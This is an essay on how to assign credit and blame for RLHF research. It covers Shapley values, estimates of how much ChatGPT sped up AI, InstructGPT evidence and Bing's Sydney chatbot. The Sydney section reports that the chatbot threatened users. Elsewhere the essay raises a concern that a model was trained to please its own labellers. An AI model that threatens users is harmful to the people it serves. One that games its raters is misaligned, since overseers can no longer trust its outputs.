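If the first two groups are independent, adding a third group with no ties to OpenAI and only a 20% chance of success raises the overall chance from 75% to 80%. If there is an even chance that the removal disables the first two, the third group raises the overall chance from 37.5% to 50%, and if they are certain to be disabled, it raises it from zero to 20%. An unconnected group therefore matters most when the others depend on one another's work, and Habryka was right to ask for one.

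The outsider's chance of developing the method also depends on how long it has. If the chance is 20% each year, it rises to 67% over five years and 89% over ten. Some of the disagreement between Habryka and Christiano comes from this, since "someone would have done it" can be true over ten years but false over one.

### Dividing credit between groups

Counterfactual contributions need not add up to 100%. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on Nuño Sempere's website, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each invented. If one had not invented it, the other still would have, so each man's counterfactual contribution is zero, and the total is zero even though the two of them gave the world calculus. When two contributors are both essential, like the company founders in the earlier example, their contributions add up to 200%.

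The essay recommends the Shapley value instead, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, credit each with the difference it makes when it joins, and average over all the orders in which they could have joined:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of contributors, $R$ is an order of joining, $P_i^R$ is the set of contributors who join before contributor $i$, and $v$ is the value of what a set of contributors achieves. The calculation is short for two groups, A and B, and a result worth 1.

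| Order of joining | Either would suffice | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| B, then A | A gets 0, B gets 1 | A gets 1, B gets 0 |
| Average | ½ each | ½ each |

Shapley values are attractive for dividing credit because the shares always add up to the whole result. But they give each group half the credit in both cases in the table, even though removing one group would prevent the result only in the second case. We therefore can't use them to determine whether ChatGPT or something like it would have come anyway.

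In a slightly more realistic example, a chatbot needs the method of the 2017 paper and at least one of two laboratories to apply it to language. These three contributors can be added in six different orders. Adding the method makes the chatbot possible in the four orders where at least one laboratory comes before it, so the method gets two-thirds of the credit. Adding a laboratory makes the chatbot possible only in the order where the method comes first and that laboratory second, so each laboratory gets one-sixth. OpenAI and DeepMind would have to share the method's two-thirds, because they developed it together.

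The shares also depend on how we group the contributors. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could each have built a popular assistant alone, each gets a third, and OpenAI and Anthropic together get two-thirds. If we count OpenAI and Anthropic as one group because of their shared staff, that group gets only half. *Shapley values* finds the same effect when it splits a government into its departments.

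Shapley values can also mislead a decision-maker. In another of the essay's examples, two donors have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project worth 15 units, which needs both donations, or separate projects worth 10 units each. If each donor maximises counterfactual impact, both choose the joint project, which produces 15 units instead of 20. Shapley values avoid this, because each donor's share of the joint project is only 7.5. But if one donor has already paid for the joint project and can't get the money back, the other can add 15 units by joining or 10 by going alone. The second donor should join, even though the Shapley share still favours going alone. Counterfactuals are therefore the better guide when other people have already made their choices, while Shapley values are more useful for sharing out credit afterwards.

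### How much faster AI came

Christiano and Habryka have both estimated how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of this work, but their three figures measure different things. The figures all appear in or under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

| Estimate | Made by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "A few days" | Christiano | The effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 |
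| 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano | How much later powerful AI would come if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT |
| 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka | The expected effect of ChatGPT, including the investment and competition it set off |

Christiano estimates, in what he calls a wild guess, that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.2% to 0.4% is about three to six days. He considers this a large effect for one person but not a major harm, partly because he thinks it may have been good for the public to wake up to AI earlier.

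The larger estimates came out of a disagreement over how much ChatGPT had increased investment in AI. Habryka first said it had added the equivalent of $10 billion, which Christiano found unreasonable. Habryka was counting everything from startups to internal spending at Google and Microsoft, a total he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano could accept an increase of 2% to 5% on that total. He guessed that it would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

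Habryka thought the extra money would do more damage than most AI spending because more of it would go directly towards powerful general systems. He guessed that this made it three to five times as effective at speeding up AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks, so Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks must also depend on his other reasons. He thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense, and that the initial investment would lead to more.

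None of the three figures is for RLHF alone. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had nearly the same effect without RLHF, so his figure for RLHF would have to be a small part of 1 to 4 weeks. He also expected that GPT-4's release, less than four months after ChatGPT's, would have shown the public how good language models had become, if people had not already found out.

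Christiano also objected to Habryka's reasoning on the grounds that many things affected investment in AI, including OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google and the invention of the transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models). If each had an effect as large as the one Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, Christiano argued, they would add up to far more than the total variation in investment. He later pointed out a weakness in his own argument, which is that independent influences partly cancel, so their variances add up rather than their sizes. A hundred independent influences of $10 billion each would produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, because $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$. It is therefore less absurd than it first appears that many separate causes each had a large effect.

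Measuring the harm in weeks also leaves out part of what Habryka feared. He worried that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race, and that governments would find AI harder to regulate once Google and Microsoft had both committed to it.

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

RLHF deserves much of the blame for the race only if ChatGPT would have been far less successful without it. The best published evidence on this is OpenAI's comparison of models in the InstructGPT paper. In *What just happened?*, Ngo mistakenly claims that a small InstructGPT beat a much larger supervised model, citing the paper's opening chart. The chart uses a supervised model only as the baseline, and plots how often labellers preferred each of the other models to it.

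Ouyang and colleagues also report a comparison that is closer to what Ngo needs. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised 175-billion-parameter model 73.4% of the time. This is a clear advantage over imitation, and a larger gain from reinforcement learning than Christiano's word "modest" suggests.

Barnes's concern that OpenAI had trained the model to please its own labellers also applies here, but the paper contains some evidence against it. A second set of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first set did. The researchers also split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the excluded group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the tastes of particular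 people. But the second set of labellers came from the same contracting companies as the first, so the test doesn't show that OpenAI's customers would have agreed with either set.

The supervised model also learned from less human data, since only InstructGPT went on to learn from the labellers' rankings. The result therefore shows the combined benefit of reinforcement learning and much more feedback, but not what OpenAI could have achieved by spending the same money on better examples, or by imitating only highly rated outputs, as it did with text-davinci-002.

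The choice of examples mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, and both models did slightly worse than the version of GPT-3 trained to imitate OpenAI's contractors. The researchers think the public collections contained too many tasks with easily checked answers. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI knew what its customers wanted, an advantage that did not come from reinforcement learning and that a competitor without customers would have lacked.

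A labeller's preference is also different from a product's success. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and OpenAI had designed it for conversation with the public. Even if people preferred its answers to an imitation model's three times out of four, they could still have signed up for the imitation model in huge numbers, since few of them had used anything better. One commenter on Christiano's essay thought a journalist or investor would have been just as impressed by a chatbot built with cruder methods. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and noticed on the day of ChatGPT's release that the new model was much better. Neither comment separates the effect of RLHF from the effects of a newer model and a longer memory.

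### What Bing's chatbot adds

Comparisons of typical answers can miss RLHF's effect on rare but very bad ones. A company might accept slightly duller answers, but it will hesitate to release a chatbot that threatens its users. Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot for Bing, did threaten users, and Ngo states as fact that Microsoft trained it without RLHF.

After OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of it. The claim about Sydney's training is conjecture. It comes from Gwern, who argued that Microsoft had too little time to build its own RLHF system and that OpenAI would not have shared its data. *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, a short post on Simon Willison's blog, raises some of the same suspicions but describes the account as speculation.

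Some later evidence supports Gwern. Microsoft's head of responsible AI engineering described simulated hostile conversations, automatic classifiers and fine-tuning, but did not mention reinforcement learning. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the model without more training. However, a Microsoft manager wrote on 1 March 2023 that Bing's new chat modes used models with different fine-tuning and RLHF. This could mean that Microsoft had only just added RLHF, as Gwern thought, or that it had used some all along.

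Even if Gwern is right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It could search the web, where it found articles about its own bad behaviour. In long conversations it sometimes lost track of who had said what and continued an argument instead of answering. Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations, which helped, and kept the product running. This counts against Habryka's description of Sydney as economically unviable, although Bing's later models did use RLHF, which he had predicted Microsoft would need.

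RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better and less likely to embarrass OpenAI. A version trained by imitation would probably still have attracted a very large audience, but OpenAI might have had to restrict it, as Microsoft did with Sydney. If so, RLHF accounts for a substantial share of ChatGPT's impact, though probably less than the half that Habryka proposed.

### One standard for credit and blame

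If other people would soon have developed RLHF, OpenAI deserves less blame for speeding up AI and less credit for making assistants safer. If a rival would have released a similar chatbot six months later, for example, OpenAI is responsible for six months of acceleration and can claim credit for six months of better-behaved assistants. A defender who says the race would have started within months anyway can't also credit OpenAI with every harmful request that chatbots have refused since. Likewise, critics who blame OpenAI's researchers for the whole race because nobody else would have built RLHF should also credit them with everything that RLHF has improved.

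Credit and blame can still differ if they attach to different parts of the work. A company that cared only about profit would have wanted a model that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers. It would have had less reason to study over-optimisation, publish its comparisons or prepare for debate between AI systems. This research was harder to replace, so the people who did it keep more of the credit for it. InstructGPT's helpfulness, which was what customers paid for, was the part that competitors were most likely to reproduce.

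RLHF can make assistants safer only in comparison with other assistants. If ChatGPT would have failed without RLHF, as Habryka thinks, RLHF helped start the race, and many of the bad answers it prevented would never have reached anyone anyway. If ChatGPT would have succeeded with imitation alone, as Christiano thinks, RLHF did little to start the race and made a popular product safer. So the more ChatGPT needed RLHF, the more blame and the less credit RLHF deserves, whereas replaceability reduces both.

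### The value of being early

Christiano can accept that RLHF was replaceable and still defend his work, because he thinks safety research is worth more when it comes sooner. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems until someone has built the basic solution. Before RLHF worked, warnings that it would eventually fail were speculative. With a working system, researchers could observe its failures and try to fix them.

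He also argues that withholding RLHF would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested in them faster once they noticed their mistake. He compares withholding it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

Ngo distrusts this argument about catching up later. In *What just happened?*, he observes that people have used it to defend faster algorithms, larger investments and greater public awareness. Each time, they assumed something else would slow progress later. If safety researchers find a reason to speed up everything, nothing is left to slow it. He also thinks the research that RLHF was meant to prepare for mostly never came. In his view, Anthropic handed more and more of the judging to AI models instead of finding reliable ways for people to check them.

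Christiano's general point is sound, since a head start on a safety problem can be valuable even when the solution would have come anyway. But the value depends on what researchers do with the extra time. He concedes that the follow-up methods worked poorly on models of GPT-3's size, so much of the head start on those methods went unused. Researchers did use it in other ways, such as studying over-optimisation and learning how to collect reliable judgements. Whether this was worth speeding up AI progress by a few days or weeks depends mainly on how dangerous that speed-up is, which we can't determine from the history of RLHF.

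### Replacements who reason alike

"Someone else would have done it" is a weaker excuse when the others would have acted for the same reasons. *Shapley values* describes a hypothetical case in which ten people each copy GPT-2 and make it freely available, causing 10 million units of harm in total. The first copy does all the damage, so each person can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused it anyway. Each person's counterfactual contribution is therefore zero, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the harm.

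Suppose all ten use this excuse and the same objection would persuade each of them. If one of them thinks it through and decides not to release the model, the others probably will too, and the harm won't happen. Each person's reasoning then has far more than a tenth of the influence on the outcome. But if even one of the ten would release the model whatever the others thought, the other nine prevent nothing by holding back. So the excuse is only as strong as the evidence that someone who doesn't share the reasoning would release the model anyway.

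DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety teams gave OpenAI's researchers weak evidence of this kind, because many members of those teams had heard the same arguments and some had helped write them. Google's and Meta's chatbot teams were better evidence, but they had not adopted RLHF. In 2022 an OpenAI researcher could reasonably have said that someone else would soon release a chatbot, but it was harder to say that someone with quite different motives would soon release one as good as ChatGPT.

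Ngo argues that people should choose as if they were choosing for many others, even when their influence on others is uncertain, because underestimating it is the more dangerous mistake. He compares people who do risky work for its marginal benefits to an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. Investors with this plan tend to overlook everyone else who has made the same one, and they make the bubble bigger.

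The same standard applies to people who withhold ideas. A commenter under Ngo's essay recalled that in early 2023 ACS, a research group, had discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. The group decided not to publish these ideas and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo praises a researcher called Janus for not publicising chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, more than a year before it became common. Other people spread both ideas anyway, so by counterfactual impact these researchers deserve only a little credit. Ngo admires them instead for giving up money or prestige to act on what they believed.
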